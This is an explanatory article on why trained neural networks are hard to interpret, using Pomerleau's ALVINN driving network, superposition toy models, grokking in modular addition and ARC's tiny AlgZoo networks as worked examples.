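# Neural networks as black boxes: why they resist analysis, and whether more training data is the only way to improve them

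## What is a neural network, and why is it called a black box?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that nobody writes by hand. A programmer arranges simple computing units in layers and connects them, and the numbers set the strength of each connection. A procedure called training then uses examples to adjust these numbers until the program's outputs are close to the wanted ones. Such networks recognise faces, translate text and run chatbots. People often call a network a "black box" because its numbers come from training rather than from a plan. They usually also complain that nobody can analyse a trained network and that the only way to improve it is to give it more training data.

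Both complaints are easier to examine on a small network such as ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network). Dean Pomerleau built it around 1990, while a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, to steer a converted Chevrolet van by camera. He published descriptions of its layout and training, one serious failure, and how he fixed it.

### From a picture to a steering command

Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), describes the network's standard layout. Software shrank each camera picture to a grid of 30 by 32 pixels and gave each pixel a number, from −1 for the darkest to +1 for the brightest. These 960 numbers formed the input layer. Next came a layer of four "hidden" units, so called because they are neither input nor output, and then an output layer of thirty units, each standing for a steering direction, from sharp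 left to sharp right. Pomerleau's *ALVINN*, the first paper on the system, describes a version with 1,217 inputs (some from a laser range finder), 29 hidden units and 46 outputs.

A single unit, or neuron, does very little. It multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed S-shaped curve that squeezes the result into the range from −1 to +1. For a hidden unit in ALVINN:

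a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉₆₀x₉₆₀ + b)

Here the x's are the pixel values, the w's are the weights, f is the curve, and b is one more weight, attached to an extra input that never changes. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. A bright pixel raises the activation if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The activations change with every picture, but the weights are fixed after training.

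Each of the four hidden units has 961 weights, counting the extra one, and each of the thirty output units has five. That makes 3,994 weights, the same total given in Waibel's lecture slides, *ALVINN*. Given the layout, those numbers determine everything the network does. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains how the software got a steering command from the output units. It found the most active one and took the centre of the hill of activation around it, so the van could also steer between two of the thirty directions.

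### Training and generalisation

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. For each picture, the target output was a smooth hill centred on the direction in which a human driver was steering at that moment. The target activation for an output unit at distance d from the centre was e^(−d²/10), which gives 0.98 for a unit half a step away, 0.80 for the next one out, and 0.54 for the one after that. The loss combines the gaps between target and actual activations into a single number, commonly by adding their squares. With squares, a unit whose activation is 0.5 and whose target is 0.8 adds 0.09 to the loss.

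Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For every weight, the computer works out whether the loss would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger, and how steeply. It then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The back-propagation algorithm finds all the slopes in one pass from the outputs back to the inputs. The computer repeats this over many pictures, and nobody specifies what a hidden unit should respond to. Pomerleau wrote in the first ALVINN paper that "the data, not the programmer" determined which features of a road scene mattered.

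Teaching ALVINN a new kind of road took about four minutes of human driving. About every 2.5 seconds, the software took a picture and made 14 altered copies in which the van appeared further to one side or pointed slightly off course, each with the steering direction corrected to match. It added these to a store of 200 pictures and updated the weights. The copies were needed because a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the original pictures never show how to get back to it.

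Pomerleau tested how much this mattered by training three networks on sets of pictures that were equal in number and differed only in variety, then letting each network drive 100 metres of bicycle path. The network trained on raw pictures alone soon drove off the right side of the path, because its training stretch had ended in a long right turn. The network trained with altered copies stayed on the path but averaged 28.9 centimetres right of centre. The third network, trained with both altered copies and the store of older pictures, had an average offset of 2.7 centimetres.

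The aim of training is generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs that were not among the training examples. A network trained on the bicycle path in one direction could also drive it in the other, and one trained in sunshine could drive in rain. But a network trained without snow could not drive in it, because the road in the processed pictures is normally brighter than the ground beside it, and snow reverses this. Researchers call such a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use a distribution shift. Pomerleau got one network to drive both with and without snow by training it on pictures of both conditions.

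### The swerve at the bridge

A less obvious shift caused the failure that people still remember ALVINN for. Pomerleau had trained a network on two miles of a four-lane divided highway, and it then drove about four miles without help. At a bridge with barriers along its edge, the van swerved sharply and the safety driver had to take over. *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a 2016 Scientific American article, opens with the incident but sets it on city streets. Pomerleau's thesis, written soon after the event, places it on the highway.

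Pomerleau found the explanation in two ways. He first compared the network's steering with a human driver's on 180 test pictures. In 32 of them, a guardrail stood on the left, where the training pictures had shown grass, and the average steering error on those more than doubled. He also drew the weights as an image. Each weight into a hidden unit belongs to one pixel, so he could arrange the weights on the pictures' 30 by 32 grid, with light squares for positive weights and dark squares for negative ones. All four hidden units had large weights in the upper corners, while the centre and bottom of the picture had little influence.

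The grass of the median strip appeared in the upper left corner. On the training stretch, a larger patch of grass had meant that the van was too far to the left and should steer right. Through gradient descent, the network had learned to steer by that pattern, but the bridge had no grass. Scientific American credits the discovery to tests with visual stimuli alone, but the thesis uses the weights to explain what the test pictures had shown.

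Pomerleau first tried to fix the problem by adding random noise to every pixel, a common remedy for a network that depends on accidents of its training set. He tried several strengths of noise, and every resulting network steered less accurately than the original. Noise hides thin features such as lane markings but leaves a large patch of grass visible, so the grass became an even better guide than before.

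He then used what he called structured noise. Three out of every four times the network was shown a picture, the software altered one connected patch of it, usually near an upper corner. It either recoloured an existing region, such as the grass, or painted in a new one, anywhere from the size of a lane marking to that of a passing truck. To give the new patches plausible shapes, the software grew them partly along the contours visible in the weights of a randomly chosen hidden unit in the faulty network that these pictures corrected.

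After this training, the error on the guardrail pictures was about the same as on the rest. The weights from the upper corners had shrunk, and the hidden units now responded mainly to the painted line at the left edge of the lane. The network's best run covered 21.2 miles of the same highway, including the bridge, and ended only where the width of the road changed. *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* (Pomerleau, 1992), a conference paper from the same year, attributes the run to modelling rare scenes, such as passing cars, that a four-minute drive hardly ever contains. The guardrail pictures are better evidence than the mileages, because the mileages compare single runs and Pomerleau himself called the earlier four miles somewhat lucky.

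Pomerleau doubted that a longer training drive would have fixed the problem. Bridges are rare, and over many miles of highway the grass is a good guide. Training lowers the total loss over all the pictures, so a network may achieve the lowest loss by following the grass, despite large errors on the few pictures without any. He considered training only on pictures where the network and the driver disagreed, which would give rare scenes more influence. But the network would then also copy the driver's lapses, and the van would still have to encounter a bridge at least once. This is reasoning rather than a measured result, but it follows directly from what gradient descent minimises.

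### Two meanings of "black box"

In the older engineering sense, a black box is a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inside is hidden. For example, an engineer might feed signals into a sealed amplifier, record the output and infer what is inside. Users of commercial chatbots are usually in the same position, because the companies don't release the weights.

Engineers at the company that built a neural network have every weight in a file and can record every activation while the network runs, but they can't explain what the numbers mean. Thomas Fel, a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute who studies large vision models, says in Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, "I think of it more as a glass box." When people call today's networks black boxes, they mostly mean that nobody can yet explain the workings in terms that people understand, even though all the parts are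 open to inspection.

ALVINN's weights could also be inspected, and Pomerleau argued in his thesis that neural networks are "not just black boxes". He could explain what some hidden units did. One had positive weights over a road-shaped region on the left of the picture and pushed the steering to the left. If the van had drifted to the right, this brought it back to the middle. Other units were harder to explain. One mostly detected the left edge of the road but also had large weights from the far right column of pixels, which Pomerleau admitted did not fit his explanation.

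To learn more than the weights could show, Pomerleau fed a network pictures in which the road's position and angle changed step by step. He multiplied each hidden unit's activation by its weight to the correct output, which gives the unit's contribution to the right answer. In one network, two of the four hidden units contributed negatively for almost every road. Their function was to suppress the wrong outputs. The same kind of test showed that a network trained on a road without left turns suppressed the correct output whenever a left turn was needed. Pomerleau could hardly have inferred this fault from the network's weights.

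Pomerleau himself said that the method needs a few smooth dimensions along which to vary the input. Driving offers two obvious ones, but speech and handwriting don't offer them as readily. ALVINN was also easier to analyze because it had only four hidden units. In 2016, Pomerleau told Scientific American that ALVINN was "a poor man's version" of the networks then in use, which already had millions of weights.

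### The claim and its parts

People often claim that a trained neural network cannot be analysed and that more training data is the only way to improve it. Either claim could be true without the other.

The claim that neural networks cannot be analysed depends on what counts as analysis. Anyone with a network's file can read its numbers, so the claim must mean that nobody can explain how the network gets from its input to its output in terms that a person can follow and that hold up under test. "Cannot" could mean either that nobody has done this so far or that nobody ever could. The existence of mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks, bears differently on each meaning.

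The claim about data can mean two things. One is that more examples improve overall performance by lowering the average loss, a relation that researchers describe with fitted formulas called scaling laws. The other is that the way to fix a particular fault, such as steering by the grass, is to add examples of the right behaviour. The same data may not do both. A thousand more miles of ordinary highway might lower ALVINN's average steering error but leave the van just as likely to swerve at the next bridge, while a few well-chosen bridge pictures might stop the swerving and barely change the average.

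On either reading, saying that only more data helps is a much stronger claim than saying that data helps, because it rules out changing the layout, choosing a different loss or altering the weights directly. The claim also depends on what counts as more data. Pomerleau fixed the swerve by making new pictures out of old ones, without driving any extra miles. He based the new pictures on his knowledge of which parts of a road scene a driver should not trust.

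## If every number can be read, why is the network hard to understand?

To explain a network, a researcher has to connect its weights to statements such as "this unit detects the left edge of the road". Several obstacles make this hard. A careful researcher can work around some of them, but others remain unsolved in large networks.

### Nobody wrote the program

In a conventional program, the programmer divides the task into steps and names them. If the program crashes, the computer can list the functions that were running at that moment, and the programmer can use the list to find the faulty line. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) point out in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* that language models offer nothing comparable. Developers respond to a fault by training the model further or rewording the prompt, which tends to fix particular instances without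 removing the cause.

The network is hard to understand because nothing in its training favours weights that a person could easily follow. Gradient descent adjusts the weights using only the loss, and two sets of weights that produce the same outputs have the same loss, even if one is easier to understand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

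This is a reason not to expect networks to be readable, but it doesn't prove that they can't be read. Anatomists worked out what the heart does, even though evolution didn't shape it to be easy to study. The remaining obstacles are the specific ways in which trained weights differ from what a reader would want.

### Information spread over many units

A network would be easiest to read if it had one neuron for each thing it can recognise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, illustrate the alternatives with an example from neuroscience. Suppose a group of neurons, each either on or off, must represent four shapes in four colours, which makes sixteen pictures. With one neuron per picture, including one for "red triangle", the group needs sixteen neurons. With one neuron for each shape and one for each colour, it needs eight. If each picture is given a binary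 number instead, it needs only four, since 2⁴ = 16.

With eight neurons, each neuron still has a meaning, such as "red", although it takes two to identify the picture. With four neurons and an arbitrary numbering of the pictures, each neuron is on for eight pictures that may have nothing in common. Researchers call both arrangements "distributed representations", which causes some confusion because only the four-neuron binary code is hard to read.

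A code with clear parts can look muddled to an observer who measures it along the wrong axes. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, one per neuron, and these numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature can correspond to a direction in this space rather than to a single neuron. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". Gender is therefore roughly a direction, and it need not line up with any one position in the list.

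A layer of two neurons is enough to show the effect. Suppose "noun" is the point (1, 0) and "plural" is the point (0, 1), so that each neuron has one meaning. If both directions are turned by 45 degrees, "noun" becomes (0.71, 0.71), "plural" becomes (−0.71, 0.71), and a plural noun, the sum of the two, becomes (0, 1.41). The next layer can still recover "noun" exactly by multiplying each activation by 0.71 and adding the results, which gives 1. With its weights adjusted in this way, the network has the same outputs as before, but both neurons now respond to both features. Solinsky and Pakhomov give a version with three neurons, in which "noun", "singular" and "animal" become lists such as (0.5, −3, 2) with no visible change in behaviour.

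The change of axes is harmless only if no function is applied to each neuron separately. Many networks apply one called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU would turn the new "plural" into (0, 0.71), which the next layer would read as half a noun and half a plural. A layer with such a function has what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, meaning that the neuron axes differ from all other directions. This makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

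Current language models contain both kinds of layer. Most of them are transformers, in which each layer reads from a running total of activations, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it. No function acts on each number in the residual stream separately, so there is no reason to expect any one of them to have a meaning. Other layers do apply a function to each activation separately, and there it makes sense to ask what a neuron responds to.

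### Different weights with the same function

Many different lists of weights can describe the same function. If two units in a hidden layer of five are swapped, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function, because each unit contributes one term to a sum in the next layer and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. Five units can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so there are 120 different lists of weights for the same function. *Data-driven effective model shows a liquid-like deep learning* (2020) gives the general count for h hidden units as h!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to h. ALVINN's four hidden units can be arranged in 24 orders, and the 29 hidden units in its first version in about 9 × 10³⁰.

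Other changes also cancel out. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes rescaling. In a ReLU network, doubling all of a unit's incoming weights doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights undoes the effect. This works with any positive factor, so there are infinitely many equivalent networks. If the activation function is instead an S-shaped curve that is symmetric about zero, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit leaves the network's output unchanged, as *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) describes. With five units, these sign changes raise the number of equivalent networks from 120 to 3,840.

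The size or sign of a single weight therefore means little by itself. A large weight into one unit may matter less than a small weight into another, depending on the units' outgoing weights. This problem is manageable, because an explanation of one version of the network holds for all the others once somebody has relabelled the units, and researchers can agree on a standard form. Elhage and colleagues, for example, rescaled every hidden unit in one of their networks before drawing it, so that its largest incoming weight was 1.

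Retraining a network from different random weights generally produces one that cannot be turned into the original by reordering or rescaling. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) took five language models of the GPT-2 design, each trained from different random weights, and ran them on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the others. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs. These neurons usually had clear interpretations, but a neuron-by-neuron account of one model would be of little use for understanding the remaining neurons in another.

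The five models may still work in similar ways despite the low figure. The same information may lie along directions that combine several neurons, and a comparison of single neurons would miss it. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) looked at larger patterns in four models that differed in their random starts, and found the overall structure strikingly similar. A cluster the paper calls a "spacing fin" appeared in all four, although it developed differently in two of them, for reasons the researchers did not know. Random starts seem to change the details much more than the broad organisation, at least in models of this kind. An explanation that relies on particular neurons is therefore less likely to hold across random starts than an explanation of what the network represents.

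### Neurons with several meanings

To find out what a neuron does, a researcher can run the network on many inputs and look at those that activate the neuron most. These inputs sometimes share an obvious theme, but not always. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe findings by Dreyer and colleagues on ResNet50, a network that sorts photographs into categories. One of its neurons responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Neurons that respond to several things that seem unrelated to people are called polysemantic. Another often-cited example, in a different image network, responds to cat faces and car fronts. For a neuron to count as polysemantic, Barez and colleagues also require that changing its activation affect the network's behaviour for each of the things it responds to.

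Polysemantic neurons make the weights ambiguous. Suppose the neuron for lipstick and wild boars has a large positive weight into a unit in the next layer. That unit could detect faces with make-up or animals in forests, and the weight would be the same in either case. Only the other neurons active at the same time show which it is. Each weight into ALVINN's hidden units came from a known pixel, but further inside a deep network, weights come from neurons with no such fixed meaning.

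They can also mislead an observer who looks only at the strongest responses. In small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary features. Nearly all of such a neuron's highest activations came from the main feature, while its lower activations came from a mixture. Someone who inspected only the top examples would label the neuron with the main feature and miss the others. Earlier work on language models had found the same pattern.

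Elhage and colleagues report, however, that some neurons in the models they studied correspond cleanly to one feature, though such neurons seemed rare in large language models. Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about how much they could learn from studying single neurons.

### The superposition hypothesis

The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by having features share neurons. Lipstick and wild boars hardly ever appear in the same photograph, so a neuron that responds to both will rarely cause confusion.

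Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether training can produce such an arrangement at all. They used a toy model, a network so small that one can see everything in it. Its only task is to squeeze a list of numbers through a narrow layer and recover the list on the other side:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one invented feature. The weights W turn it into a shorter list h of m numbers. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in h. Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns exchanged, uses the same directions to read the features back. The bias b adds a constant to each feature's reading, and ReLU then sets negative values to zero to give the output x′. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features the researchers had declared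 more important.

They also controlled how rare the features were. Each feature was zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Because the researchers had invented the features, they knew what the network ought to represent, which nobody knows for a real network.

How the trained network represented five features in two dimensions depended on sparsity. When all the features were always present, it gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represented four features, using two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

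The pentagon shows how this can work. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If all directions have length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for directions 144 degrees apart. A feature present at strength 1 therefore also produces a reading of 0.31 for each neighbour, even when both neighbours are absent. A bias of −0.31 reduces this false reading, called interference, to zero. The table shows the readings before and after the bias and ReLU, first with feature 1 alone and then with features 1 and 3 together.

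| Feature | Direction | Reading, only 1 present | Output | Reading, 1 and 3 present | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

With one feature present, the network identifies it correctly and the interference disappears, but the bias lowers the output from 1 to 0.69. Making all five directions about a fifth longer and setting the bias to −0.45 would restore the output to 1 and still cancel the interference, but a feature at strength 0.5 would then come out as only 0.28. Training therefore involves a compromise. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained pentagons had a slight negative bias, with the lengths of the directions adjusted to compensate.

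When features 1 and 3 are present together, the network misses both and outputs feature 2, which is absent. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, retells the example with everyday concepts at the corners of the pentagon. In that version, "dog" and "heart" together might come out as "apple".

Such failures are less common when features are sparse. If each of the five features is present 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 8 per cent of inputs. If each is present half the time, this happens in 81 per cent of inputs, and the failures outweigh the benefit of sharing.

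ReLU is as necessary as sparsity. Without it, the loss takes approximately this form, where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Iᵢ its importance:

loss ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The left-hand sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the right-hand sum is the loss from interference. With equal importance, ignoring three of five features gives a loss of 3. A pentagon with directions of length 1 represents all five features, but its squared overlaps add up to 7.5, mostly from the −0.81s. Representing more features than there are dimensions therefore never lowers a linear network's loss. With ReLU and one feature present at full strength, the negative overlaps add no loss because ReLU sets their readings to zero. The pentagon's loss falls to just under 1, and the bias reduces it further.

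A layer with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with n. A network can't necessarily use them all. Elhage and colleagues derived a limit on the number of features in their toy model that, for a given sparsity, grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

The narrow layer in this model has no ReLU of its own, so its axes can be rotated freely and its individual neurons have no particular meaning. The researchers therefore added a ReLU to that layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, superposition made more and more of the neurons in these networks polysemantic, meaning that each represented several features.

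Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, though there is some evidence for it. The toy model predicts more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer, and Elhage and colleagues note that InceptionV1, an image classifier, has more of them in its later layers, which respond to more specific and presumably rarer things. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of the toy results, so those parts are solid, but they concern toy networks.

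Superposition implies that neurons have several meanings, but such polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition, as Barez and colleagues stress. In the example with "noun" and "plural", both neurons responded to both features even though two dimensions were enough for two features. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can arise in training even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the causes they identified were noise in the neurons and a training penalty that favours sparse activity. Researchers can extract readable features from language models with sparse autoencoders, but this is not conclusive evidence of superposition either, since such methods may find readable features where there is no superposition.

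If the hypothesis is right, nobody could list a network's features by going through its neurons, or even know how many features to look for. The weights would be misleading too. In the pentagon, the product WᵀW contains a connection of 0.31 between unrelated features, purely because their directions overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes such connections as a central problem in explaining a model's behaviour in general rather than on one example.

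### Parts that interact and stand in for each other

A natural way to find out what a part does is to remove it and see what changes. This works well if the effects of the parts add up, but in a neural network they often don't.

Suppose two hidden units both detect the edge of the road. Each has an activation of 1 and a weight of 3 into the same output unit, which applies tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. With both units working, the output is tanh(6), or 0.99999. With either one removed, it is tanh(3), or 0.995. With both removed, it is 0. An experimenter who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they determine the output. If the output unit only added up its inputs, removing one hidden unit would halve the output.

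Here the spare capacity exists before anyone removes anything. Barez and colleagues also mention the hydra effect, which McGrath and colleagues described in 2023. After researchers switch off one layer of a language model, later layers can change what they do and partly compensate. So if removing a part changes little, the part may be unimportant, or something else may have taken over. A large change is more informative, and removing some parts does produce one. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up to the comparison of five GPT-2 models, reports that removing the neurons with counterparts in the other models significantly raised the loss.

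Some parts of a network make sense only as corrections to other parts. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features with 40 neurons. The obvious method uses two neurons for each feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. When the features were sparse, the trained network represented more features than it had neurons. Two features, A and B, illustrate an arrangement they found in a network of this type. A shared neuron has a weight of 2 from A and −½ from B, and passes its activation on with a weight of ½ to A's output and 2 to B's output.

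When A is 1, the shared neuron's activation is 2. This correctly adds 1 to A's output but also adds 4 to B's, which should be zero. Another neuron pushes B's output far below zero, and the final ReLU turns that negative number into zero. Anyone who studied the correcting neuron alone would find that it suppresses B in response to A, even though the task doesn't link A and B. It does this because the shared neuron wrongly adds to B's output.

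For the same reasons, an explanation can be true but incomplete. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers may find one route that contributes to an output and miss others that run in parallel. It is then hard to tell whether the known route alone could produce the behaviour.

### Size

A person reading one weight per second could read ALVINN's 3,994 weights in 67 minutes. Pythia-70M, a small language model in which Solinsky and Pakhomov traced how verbs come to agree with their subjects in number, has about 70 million weights. Reading them all would take more than two years without a break. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite only a rumour that the largest commercial models have trillions of weights, and reading one trillion would take about 32,000 years.

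Computers can read the numbers quickly, but testing how the parts work together is harder. One part can make up for the loss of another, so researchers have to test combinations as well as single parts. Four hidden units form only 6 pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500. If groups of every size are counted, including the empty group, four units form 16 and 1,000 form 2¹⁰⁰⁰, far too many for any computer to test. Researchers therefore have to guess which groups are worth examining, and they may miss an important one.

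Behaviour also becomes harder to analyse as models grow more capable. ALVINN produced one steering direction from one picture, but a language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of a single token. Behaviour that develops over a long answer is much harder to isolate and summarise.

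Size alone would not make a network a black box. Teams of programmers can maintain conventional programs with millions of lines because the code is divided into named parts with limited connections between them. In a neural network, nobody has labelled the parts and any of them may interact, so these difficulties grow with size. Barez and colleagues regard the limits of present analysis as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. The toy models only partly support this judgement about future research, because Elhage and colleagues knew in advance which features to look for. Researchers can at least avoid the problem of size by training a network with a handful of units on a simple task.

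## Can even a small network be fully understood?

A researcher who trains a small network on a simple task knows the right answers, can often try every possible input and can look at every unit. If the researcher still can't explain the network, its size can't be the reason. Researchers have worked out in detail how one such network with more than 200,000 weights does its task, but they have so far failed to explain another with only 432.

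### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network had to add two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to 112, on a clock with 113 hours, which means outputting the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. It was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

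The network had a single layer, with 512 neurons and an attention part that carries information about a and b to the position of the answer. Its published dimensions imply about 226,000 weights. The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on most others. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

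The trained network treats numbers as angles. Its first weights turn a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle, and do the same for b. The frequency w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The attention part and the neurons then combine the two points using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

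A sum above 112 needs no special treatment, because a full turn leads back to the same point. The output weights then give every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constant, so the weights can store them. The score is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. If k is 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a whole number of turns. The network therefore added up the scores for five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. That same wrong answer scores 0.998, −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418 on them. If they all count equally, its total is about 1.4, while the correct answer gets 5.

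Nanda and colleagues tested this account by examining the network's weights and then by changing its activations and outputs. If the account is right, the weights from the neurons to the outputs should consist of ten wave patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Subtracting these patterns left less than 0.55 per cent of the whole. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70 per cent, so what the account leaves out was, on balance, noise.

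The researchers also removed only the ten patterns from the neurons' activations. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. No other part of the network compensated for the removal, although later layers sometimes do this in language models.

The explanation also accounted for the delay in training. The researchers followed the circular method as it formed by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The method grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, but the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat, so the outputs alone would not have shown this progress. The sudden improvement came afterwards, when weight decay, a constant pull of all weights towards zero, removed what the network had memorised.

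This is about as complete as explanations of trained networks get, but it took a lot of manual work and doesn't carry over directly to other tasks. Even networks trained on the same task can learn different methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that Zhong and colleagues named the circular method the "clock" and found that some networks learn another one, which they called "pizza". A single network can also run several methods in parallel.

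The success also depended on looking for waves. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to related tasks, notes that this kind of analysis is specific to modular addition. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime p seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a different and less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this was an artefact of looking for the wrong pattern. Every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Once the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding on a circle. A mathematician could have guessed this arrangement, but for most of what a language model does, nobody has a comparable theory to suggest where to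 look.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of much smaller networks, as a challenge. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and are trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The task that ARC's researchers have studied longest is the "second argmax", which is to give the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 4, 9, 7, the answer is the third position.

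The networks for this task are recurrent, meaning that they read one number at a time and update a small set of hidden activations after each. The smallest has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. It has ten weights. ARC also gives a tidy version with hand-picked weights, which is the easiest place to start. If p and q are the two hidden activations, both zero at first, and x is the number just read, then:

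new p = ReLU(x − p + q)

new q = ReLU(−x − q + p)

score for the first position = p − q

score for the second position = q − p

Suppose the numbers are 3 and 1. After the network reads the first number, p is 3 and q is 0. After it reads the second, p is ReLU(1 − 3) = 0 and q is ReLU(−1 + 3) = 2. The scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position. In general, the network subtracts one number from the other, so p ends up as the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and q as the amount by which the first exceeds the second.

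The trained version is less tidy and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 pairs. Each pair of numbers is a point in a plane, which the ReLUs divide into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the second position's score minus the first's has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and both coefficients are positive. In four of the wedges, the relative size of the coefficients guarantees the right answer. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the answer should switch. There the coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network switches its answer at a very slight angle to that line.

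The network gives wrong answers only in two thin slivers, one in each wedge, between the correct line and its own line. Their combined angle is about 1/2,048 of a radian. The test numbers come from a normal distribution, which makes all directions in the plane equally likely. The share of wrong answers is therefore 1/2,048 divided by the full circle's 2π radians, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

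### What would count as full understanding?

That calculation is what ARC calls an explanation, an estimate of a network's accuracy deduced from its weights. People usually measure accuracy by running the network on random inputs and counting the mistakes, which shows how often it is right but not why. A deduced estimate can still be poor, since anyone could guess 10 per cent for a network that chooses among ten positions. ARC therefore compares the estimate's error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. For the ten-weight network, a handful of operations matched the precision of tens of thousands of samples.

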